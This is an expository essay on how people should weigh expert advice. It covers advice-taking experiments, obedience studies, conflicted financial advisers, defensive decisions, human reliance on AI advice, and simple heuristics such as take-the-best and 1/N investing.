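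Raz's main argument concerns track records. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, Marta is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, we can expect:

| | Marta is right | Marta is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert is right | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Expert is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They disagree on 44 questions, and the expert is right on 32 of those. If Marta follows her own opinion on half of the 44, and is no better than chance at picking which half, she will be right on 48 + 16 + 6 = 70 questions. If she always follows the expert, she will be right on 80.

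Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that the chooser could get the same score by weighing the expert's verdict so heavily that it always decides her answer. The chooser could also do better than always following the expert if she made an exception whenever she was certain the expert was wrong. In the example, each correct exception would add a right answer and each mistaken one would remove one, so exceptions help only if she is right in more than half of them. The managers who overruled the job test presumably felt sure too. Lackey's policy works for a chooser whose certainty is reliable,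 and much of the evidence on confidence suggests that hers may not be.

Weighing has another advantage, which Raz's count of right answers doesn't show. When Marta and the expert agree, they are right 48 times in 56, or 86% of the time. When they disagree, the expert is right 73% of the time. Suppose that acting on a correct verdict gains €1,000, acting on a wrong one loses €3,000, and doing nothing costs nothing. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. If Marta ignores her own opinion, she will act on all 100 verdicts and make 80 × €1,000 − 20 × €3,000 = €20,000. If she acts only when she agrees with the expert, she will make 48 × €1,000 − 8 × €3,000 = €24,000. She should never reverse the expert's verdict here because of her own opinion, but she can use her opinion to judge how much to rely on the verdict.

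This gain depends on her having evidence that the expert hasn't already used. Defenders of replacement say that experts have usually considered a novice's reasons, so she would count them twice. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, answers with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who trained as a pilot. He had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet, but his instructor told him, without explanation, to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan. By contrast, a patient who knows she reacted badly to a drug ten years ago can ask whether the doctor has seen that in her notes.

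The two sides also disagree about absurd advice. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding him as an authority, and then has no reason to obey. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows, which is already a kind of weighing. Lackey worries more about people raised in a cult or a racist group, who may sincerely judge its leaders to be reliable and would then disregard evidence against them. Thomas Grundmann, who defends replacement, allows a novice to reject a claim if other experts disagree, if it contains a logical mistake, or if it conflicts with what is known in another field. Jäger points out that a novice in a thoroughly corrupt community may have none of these checks. Weighing might not help her either, since most of what she would weigh comes from the same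 community.

Jäger describes a middle position, held by several philosophers, that replacement is sometimes appropriate, for example when the novice has no idea of the answer and knows that the expert is highly reliable. The arithmetic supports this, since a person who is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions gains nothing by adding her opinion to anyone's. But the more information a person has that the expert lacks, the more she loses by setting it aside.

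An expert on coffee grinders also has no special knowledge of how much risk Marta can bear. In the cautious version of the launch example, she should launch only if the chance of success is above 50%. When Petra recommends a launch, the chance is 32 in 68, or 47%, so Marta should not launch, even though she trusts Petra's record completely. She would do better to ask her advisers how likely the grinder is to succeed than whether to launch it.

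## How people follow advice and authority in practice

Felix's advice about the coffee grinder is worth €32,000 to Marta only if she acts on it. She will lose some of that value if she trusts her own judgement too much, and she could lose money if she trusts a worse adviser too much. Psychologists have found that people make both mistakes, mostly in different kinds of experiment.

### Moving part of the way towards advice

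In the standard experiment, a *judge* estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. Researchers measure how far she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Marta expects the grinder to sell 8,000 units and an adviser expects 12,000. If she revises her estimate to 9,200, she has given the advice a weight of 1,200 ÷ 4,000 = 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the adviser's estimate.

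Across 129 samples with 17,296 people, the average weight people gave to advice was 0.39. That is too low if the judge's and adviser's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent and average zero. If each estimate has an average squared error of 1, giving the advice a weight of *w* produces an average squared error of (1 − w)² + w². This error is smallest when *w* is 0.5, where it equals 0.5. At a weight of 0.39 it is 0.52, so a judge who always used that weight would get 95% of the possible reduction in error.

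Few judges give advice the same weight every time. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that people often keep their own estimate or switch to the adviser's instead of averaging the two. Suppose a judge ignores half the advice she gets and gives the rest a weight of 0.78. Her average weight is still 0.39, but her average squared error is 0.83 times what it would be without advice, which is only about a third of the possible benefit. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues use a statistical method that separates whether people change their estimates from how much they change them.

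People also respond too weakly to how good the adviser is. On average they give a weight of 0.48 to advisers described as good, 0.32 to those described as poor, and 0.37 when they know nothing about the adviser's quality. The best weight is 0.8 for an adviser whose typical error is half the judge's and 0.2 for one whose typical error is twice the judge's. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. A judge with eight independent advisers as accurate as she is should give her own estimate a weight of only one ninth.

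One explanation for people's caution about advice is that they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. Advisers in experiments usually have nothing to gain by misleading people, but *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that caution is sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can do serious harm.

The usual pattern reverses when people feel they have little to go on. When they know nothing about the adviser, they give advice a weight of 0.35 if the question has a definite answer and 0.55 if it is uncertain or a matter of opinion. Having no opinion can even make people more accurate. When Yaniv asked people to estimate the calories in various foods from other people's estimates, those who didn't know which food the estimates were about came closer to the truth than those who knew and could first form their own view.

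### Obedience to authority

The best-known evidence that people defer too much comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Participants believed they were teaching word pairs to another volunteer, and an experimenter told them to give this learner a stronger electric shock after each mistake, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts, although the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and later fell silent.

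The rate of obedience varied greatly with the setting, so the 65% figure does not measure human obedience in general, though it is often quoted as if it did. About one participant in five continued to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, one in ten when two fellow teachers refused to go on, and none when two experimenters gave contradictory orders. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry combined 21 versions of the experiment in 2014 and found that 44% of 740 participants had obeyed fully.

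Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they believed in the scientific project. They point to the experimenter's four set prompts, which ran from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, nobody who heard the fourth prompt continued. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who heard the fourth prompt had already resisted the first three.

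Some participants also suspected a trick. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. This belief was more common among those who had refused to finish (63%) than among those who had obeyed (48%). The obedience rate therefore overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone on a scientist's orders, though nearly half of those who obeyed said they had no doubts.

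In a 1966 hospital study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a doctor they had never met telephoned 22 nurses on their wards and ordered a dose of an unfamiliar drug that was twice the maximum printed on the label. Twenty-one were on their way to give it when a researcher stopped them. Of 33 nurses and nursing students who only read about the situation, 31 said they would refuse.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, when only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give an overdose of Valium. The nurses knew the drug well and were free to talk to colleagues, and the caller gave the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the comparison whether knowing the drug or being able to ask someone made the difference. Either would fit Milgram's finding that obedience falls when people have another source of guidance.

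Financial advice carries less authority than a doctor's order, but it can still replace some of a person's own calculation. In 2009 Jan Engelmann and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 people while they chose between sure payments and lotteries, sometimes with a recommendation from an expert economist. The advice moved their choices towards the expert's cautious strategy. Activity in some brain regions correlated with the value of the lotteries when people chose alone, but not when they had advice. The researchers concluded that people hand over part of the work of valuing the options to the expert. The change in choices is good evidence that advice influences people, but the scans are weaker evidence of how, because a study of 24 people can easily miss a correlation that is still there.

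### Advisers who gain from the choice

A financial adviser may earn more from some recommendations than from others. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. When auditors presented a portfolio that chased recent returns, which suits advisers' financial interests, the advisers encouraged it. When auditors presented a well-diversified portfolio with low fees, the advisers still pushed them towards actively managed funds with higher fees. In a statement to Congress, Schoar added that honest advisers may struggle to compete for clients who know little about finance, because rivals can attract them with exaggerated claims.

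In a 2021 article, Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero compared the personal accounts of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds for themselves. After fees, their own investments did about 3% a year worse than comparable benchmarks, much like their clients' investments. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they weren't just setting an example to help sales. A ban on commissions wouldn't correct a mistake that advisers make with their own money. Copying what experts buy for themselves also has limits, because an expert can sincerely believe in a bad investment.

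Regulators often require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest so that clients can allow for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in 2005 with jars of coins. Participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, with help from advisers who had taken a closer look.

| How the researchers paid advisers | Average value advisers suggested |
|---|---|
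| For accurate guesses | About $16 |
| For high guesses, without telling the guessers | About $20 |
| For high guesses, and the guessers knew | About $24 |

Guessers who knew about the advisers' conflict of interest discounted the advice more than those who didn't, but the difference was less than $3, while disclosure had raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The informed guessers earned less than the uninformed ones. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

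Disclosure can also put pressure on clients. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later. Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In a 2014 study by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved.

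### Choosing what is easiest to defend

An employee may want advice for protection as much as for information. Suppose Marta leaves the launch decision to a manager, Tom. He gets a €5,000 bonus if the grinder succeeds, and a failure costs him the equivalent of €10,000 in pay and reputation. Launching is worth 0.4 × €5,000 − 0.6 × €10,000 = −€4,000 to him, so he doesn't launch, and the company forgoes an expected €20,000. Suppose instead that a consultant will endorse any plan, and Tom loses only €2,000 if an endorsed plan fails. Launching becomes worth 0.4 × €5,000 − 0.6 × €2,000 = €800 to him. He has a reason to hire the consultant at the company's expense, even though the endorsement contains no information.

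Someone makes a *defensive decision* when she passes over the option she thinks best for her organisation or client for one that protects her from blame. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers reported that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that half or more of their decisions were defensive.

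One manager hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, though an outside candidate seemed better. Another kept a senior colleague in post to avoid a confrontation, and reported that parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Of the examples managers gave, 35% were mainly about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to superiors. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams treated failures as something to learn from.

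The researchers think the true rate is higher, because people are reluctant to admit such choices. But the question was about decisions with "a defensive component", which could include many that managers would have made anyway. The survey also can't show that blame causes defensiveness. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 315 managers different scenarios. Managers chose more defensively only when the team in the scenario made it unsafe to admit mistakes and its leader also lacked authenticity. The researchers put the cost of defensive decisions at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, but they describe this as a first estimate, and it is much less secure than the experimental result.

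Medicine has better field evidence. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, David Studdert and colleagues found that 93% practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering scans that patients didn't need. That figure shows how many doctors ever do it but gives little indication of how much care it affects. In a 1996 paper, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared American states and found that laws limiting doctors' liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5–9%, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Active-duty soldiers can't sue over treatment in military hospitals, and Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this rule in a 2019 article to estimate that immunity from lawsuits lowers spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Both estimates are far below the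 30% of American health spending that a healthcare staffing company once attributed to defensive medicine.

### Advice from formulas and AI

People often reject formulas that would help them. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched a formula make forecasts, including some bad ones, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

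Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. In their judge–adviser experiments, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible, since Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had already reported evidence of over-reliance in 1999. In a simulated cockpit, people with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without one.

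People's opinions of an AI adviser are a poor guide to its influence. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 pension savers in South Korea divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by an AI model. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios, close to the weight people usually give human advice. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. People took on more or less risk depending on which recommendation they saw, without earning a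 detectably better return for that risk.

#### Telling right advice from wrong

A saver can move halfway towards a recommended portfolio, but a doctor who disagrees with an AI system about a diagnosis has to judge which of them is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people make this kind of judgement in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited.

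| | Took the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 80% |
| Chanda and colleagues, all cases | 64% | 65% |
| Same doctors, a citation seemed to support the AI | 77% | 35% |
| Same doctors, no citation seemed to support it | 34% | 92% |

In the ten datasets, people stuck to their own answers too often. Out of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with them in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up with the correct answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 80% of those where it was wrong, or about 18 cases in total. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have been right in about 21. This stubbornness may help explain why, in a trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, access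 to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did well alone.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer separately, then having a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settle any disagreement. This method did better than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it required a second person in 22–49% of cases. By the averages above, it gets about 21 of the 34 disputed cases right, no more than always switching to the AI would. The method is more attractive where the AI is less reliable or where a person must take responsibility for the decision.

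The doctors in the other study gained more from advice. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, and they corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. Citations that seemed supportive made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. The doctors judged whether a citation was supportive, so some of the effect may come from answers that looked plausible anyway. The figures for wrong advice in the last two rows are based on only 23 and 25 cases. The system ran on a fairly weak model, Llama 4 Scout. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly, and doctors who resist advice miss more correct answers when the adviser is more accurate.

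#### When researchers plant the errors

Other experiments deliberately put errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. On six fictitious cases, doctors who could consult ChatGPT's ordinary suggestions scored 85%, while those given suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73%. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

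Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) compared people with and without access to an AI chatbot. In the first experiment, access raised accuracy on reasoning puzzles by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong. If those effects didn't depend on the chatbot's error rate, access would help on average as long as the chatbot was right more than 15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 37.5% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong answers much more often when they earned money for accuracy and got immediate feedback, though wrong advice still did some harm.

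AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people hard questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to the advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes restored only part of people's caution. Because the researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, these figures don't show how access affects answers to ordinary questions. But they suggest that someone for whom a wrong answer would be worse than no answer should decide whether she knows enough before she asks the AI.

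Many expert decisions can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced data analysts work with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. At each of four points where two methods were defensible, a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for, without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. This wasn't a mistake, since either method was reasonable, but in an exploratory analysis the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who reads such a report, or asks its author to explain it, may be unable to tell how much of the judgement came from the AI.

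## Choosing on a few facts: when ignoring information helps

Someone without a trusted adviser can still choose quickly by looking at only a few facts. A diner may pick the fuller of two restaurants without comparing the menus, and an investor may split her savings equally among the funds on offer. Keeney and Raiffa, who extended decision analysis to choices with conflicting aims, thought that rules for choosing on one attribute at a time would "rarely pass a test of reasonableness". Gigerenzer and Brighton point out in *Homo Heuristicus* that Keeney and Raiffa didn't run such a test. When psychologists ran such tests in the 1990s, several very simple rules predicted new cases better than a standard statistical method that used all the facts.

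### Four simple rules

Suppose Marta could make her grinder in steel or plastic and wants to predict which would sell more. She has five cues and knows from past products how reliable each one is. A cue's *validity* is the share of its predictions that were correct, counting only pairs of products in which it favoured one over the other.

| Cue | Validity | Steel | Plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a two-year guarantee | 85% | Yes | Yes |
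| Testers preferred it | 80% | Yes | No |
| Costs less than €100 | 70% | No | Yes |
| A large chain will stock it | 65% | No | Yes |
| Fits in a kitchen drawer | 60% | No | Yes |

*Take-the-best* uses the most valid cue that separates the options:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If it favours one option, choose that option and stop.
3. If it doesn't, go to the next cue. If no cue separates the options, guess.

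Both versions have the guarantee, so Marta moves on to the testers. They preferred steel, so she predicts that steel will sell more and never looks at the price. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all the same weight. Plastic has four and steel has two, so tallying predicts that plastic will sell more.

Both rules ignore how large each difference is. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes how this helps tallying by preventing one extreme figure from deciding the result.

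If the cues are independent, Marta can work out which rule is right here by multiplying odds, as she did with her advisers. The testers' preference gives odds of 4 to 1 for steel. The other three cues together give odds of 7/3 × 13/7 × 3/2 = 6.5 to 1 for plastic, so plastic is the better prediction, with a probability of about 62%. If the testers' preference had a validity of 90%, its odds of 9 to 1 would outweigh the other three cues together, and steel would be the better prediction. Take-the-best loses no accuracy by stopping early when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined.

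A *fast-and-frugal tree* sorts cases into categories instead of comparing two options. It consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. For each question before the last, one answer classifies the case and the other leads to the next question. Either answer to the last question classifies the case. Doctors use trees like this to decide whether someone with a sprained ankle needs an X-ray.

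The *1/N rule* divides money equally among N options, so someone investing €12,000 in four funds puts €3,000 in each. It needs no past data. A version appears in the Talmud, where a fourth-century rabbi advises keeping a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

### Why using less can predict better

Statisticians divide a method's average squared error into three parts:

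error = bias² + variance + noise

A method may make different predictions when it is given different samples of past cases. *Bias* is how far the average of these predictions is from the truth. *Variance* is how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose having a large chain stock a product adds 1.5 thousand sales, though Marta doesn't know this. She could always assume it adds 1 thousand. This fixed weight is wrong by 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25, but it has no variance because it never changes. Or she could estimate the weight from *n* past products. Her estimate would be right on average, but with a small sample it could easily be much too high or too low. Suppose its variance is 4/*n*.

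| Past products | Error from the fixed weight | Error from the estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The fixed weight does better until she has 16 products to learn from. If noisier sales raised the variance to 8/n, the fixed weight would do better until she had 32. If the fixed weight were wrong by 1 instead of 0.5, she would need only four products to match it.

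The table leaves out noise, which adds the same amount to both columns. If the noise is 4, the total errors with eight products are 4.25 and 4.5, a difference of about 6%. This is one reason simple and complex methods often perform similarly.

A flexible method can fit known cases well but predict new ones poorly. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 days from London's temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days, because the more flexible ones had also reproduced chance ups and downs in the sample.

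### Two heuristics against regression

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known comparison in 1999. They used 20 datasets on subjects ranging from house prices to the sleep of mammals. In each, the task was to say which of two cases had the higher value, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The rival method was *multiple regression*, which estimates a weight for each cue while allowing for overlaps among them. The researchers fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

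| Method | Cues used per prediction | Correct on the cases used to build it | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit known cases best but predicted new ones worst. Take-the-best got three more predictions right in every hundred than regression did, using less than a third of the information. Before presenting this result in talks, the researchers asked experienced decision theorists to guess it. Most expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to do better.

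The set-up helped the heuristics in two ways. The researchers reduced each cue to "high" or "low", which discarded detail that regression could have used. Many of the datasets were also small. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the house-price dataset, which has ten cues and only 22 houses. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses, but worse when both learned from 100.

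In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more powerful methods, including a small neural network, at judging which of two cities has more people. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when all of them learned from up to 40% of the cities, and did worse when they learned from more. But the researchers tested the methods on all the cities, including those used for learning, which favours methods that overfit. When Henry Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

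Gigerenzer and Brighton traced this success to ignoring overlaps among cues. They tried a version of take-the-best that allowed for overlaps when it ranked the cues, and its accuracy fell to about the level of the complex methods. But ignoring overlaps doesn't always help. In an artificial environment with unrelated cues, each stronger than all the weaker ones combined, ordinary take-the-best had no bias, but its predictions varied more from sample to sample than those of the version that allowed for overlaps, so it did worse.

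### Customers who may not come back

A retailer wants to send catalogues to people who are likely to buy again. Managers often use the *last-purchase rule*, which researchers call the hiatus heuristic, and treat a customer as inactive if she has bought nothing for nine months. Marketing researchers prefer the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates how often each customer buys and how likely she is to have left for good.

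Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared the two in 2008 with data from three companies. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Taking Heuristics Seriously*, reports how many customers each method classified correctly:

| Company | Last-purchase rule | Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Clothing retailer | 83% | 75% |
| Online CD retailer (six-month limit) | Tie | Tie |

The managers' rules of thumb did at least as well as the models on most of the tasks the researchers tried, but they did worse at predicting all customers' combined purchases. A company deciding how much stock to order should therefore still consider the models.

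The model may have done poorly because its standard version leaves out factors such as advertising campaigns and regular buying patterns. *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017) describes a newer version that includes them. But more information doesn't always help. *Prediction with Smart Data* compares the last-purchase rule with machine learning and other complex methods on 60 datasets from business, sport, weather and medicine. The rule predicted better in many of them, and giving the complex methods more variables did not improve their predictions. This had less to do with sample size than with the time since the last event, which was by far the best cue in most of the datasets.

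### A tree for spotting weak banks

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, asked whether simple rules could have identified the banks that got into trouble in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Most of the team worked at the Bank of England or with Gigerenzer in Berlin. They collected figures from the end of 2006 for 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which later failed or needed a rescue. The 2021 version of their tree asks up to four questions about a bank:

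1. Is its capital less than 4.1% of its total assets? If so, give it a red flag.
2. Is the stock-market value of the bank less than 16.8% of its assets, counting safer assets for less? If so, give it a red flag.
3. Does it have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which is mostly money borrowed from other institutions and investors? If so, give it a green flag.
4. Are its retail loans less than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, give it a green flag. If not, give it a red one.

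The Swiss bank UBS had capital of only 1.7% of its assets, so the tree gives it a red flag at the first question. Its answers to the second and fourth questions would have looked healthy, and a regression might have let those answers offset the first. UBS later needed substantial support from the Swiss authorities. The tree gives the American bank Wachovia a green flag at the last question, though Wachovia failed too, partly because of its risky mortgages.

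The full tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed and 50% of those that survived. The first question alone flagged 74% and 35%. If these rates held for all 116 banks, the full tree would catch about three more of the failing banks and wrongly flag about eleven more of the survivors. It is the better choice only if missing a failing bank is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

Aikman and colleagues also compared trees with a regression that used the same facts. They built the models on 70% of the banks, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. With four facts, the regression did better than a computer-built tree but not better than the researchers' own tree. With three, the computer-built tree tended to do better than the regression. The researchers reasonably conclude that the methods perform about equally well and that the tree is easier to explain.

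The researchers chose the facts after seeing which ones had worked in this crisis, so both methods may do worse in the next one. Banks also respond to rules. The ratio of capital to total assets was a worse guide among American banks, which already had to keep it above a legal minimum.

### Dividing money equally

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to get the best balance of risk and return from a set of investments. To use his method, an investor needs to know each investment's expected return, how much its price fluctuates, and how closely the prices move together. According to Gigerenzer, Markowitz used the 1/N rule for his own retirement savings, dividing the money equally among the investments.

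DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, used seven sets of monthly returns to compare the rule with 14 ways of calculating the best portfolio, including several designed to allow for errors in the estimates. In the main tests, they used each method every month to choose a portfolio for the next month, based on the previous 120 months of returns. They measured performance by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns fluctuate. They also measured how much trading each method required and the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio.

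| Investments | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method on new months | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Stock markets of different countries | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

An investor who had known the true figures would have done much better with Markowitz's method than by dividing her money equally (the 1/N rule), but with estimates from past data she would have done worse. None of the other 13 methods consistently beat the 1/N rule either.

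Small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the portfolio. Suppose two investments both have an expected return of 8%, fluctuate equally and move almost exactly together (a correlation of 0.99). The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor estimates the first return at 9% instead, following the method means putting 635% of her money into the first investment and betting 535% against the second. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 investments resembling American shares, Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the 1/N rule.

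Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that this popular story oversimplifies the research behind it. DeMiguel and colleagues used the 1/N rule as a minimum standard that better methods ought to beat, and did not recommend it. They applied it mainly to ready-made groups of shares, such as whole industries, so their results don't show that an investor should put equal amounts into a handful of companies.

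#### The optimisers' reply

In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued that optimisation did badly in such contests because its inputs were bad. They said nobody should expect the last five or ten years of returns to be a good forecast. When they used much longer records, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones on new data. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected in 2012 that the contest had focused on portfolios especially sensitive to estimation errors. They designed methods that trade less, and these beat the 1/N rule even after high trading costs.

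These replies are convincing about optimisation in general, but an investor still has to know beforehand which inputs and which method to trust. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that equal weighting is still hard to beat.

The result of the 1/N rule also depends on which options are listed. If a pension plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, an equal division puts 80% of the money into shares. If it offers one share fund and four bond funds, only 20% goes into shares. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 2001 that savers' choices shifted with the mix of funds on offer. The right amount of risk depends on a saver's age and income, which are unrelated to the number of funds listed.

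### Giving information less weight instead of ignoring it

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can beat regression but argue that ignoring information is never the best policy. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a model starts with a *prior*, a set of assumptions that it revises as data come in. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the model's predictions.

One model has an adjustable prior and behaves much like ordinary regression when that prior is very weak. As the prior gets stronger, the differences among the cues' weights shrink until all cues count equally, which is tallying. A second model reduces the influence of overlaps among cues and can become take-the-best when its prior is infinitely strong. In this sense, a heuristic is a Bayesian model with a prior so strong that certain kinds of evidence have no effect on it.

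Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of different strengths on the same 20 datasets that had made the heuristics famous. A prior of medium strength did best on every one. They also found that regression beat tallying when both methods were given, in advance, whether each cue counted for or against an option. Regression's earlier poor performance was therefore partly due to getting the direction of cues wrong in small samples.

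With 16 past products, Marta's fixed weight and estimated weight each have an error of 0.25, and averaging them halves that error. The average keeps half the bias, which contributes 0.0625, and a quarter of the variance, which contributes another 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. At any sample size, the right mixture of the two weights has a lower error than either alone.

But she has to know the right mixture, which depends on how wrong the fixed weight is. With four past products, an equal mixture has an error of about 0.31, worse than the fixed weight's 0.25. Parpart and colleagues identified the best priors by their results on the test cases, so someone making a real prediction would still need a way to choose the prior's strength beforehand.

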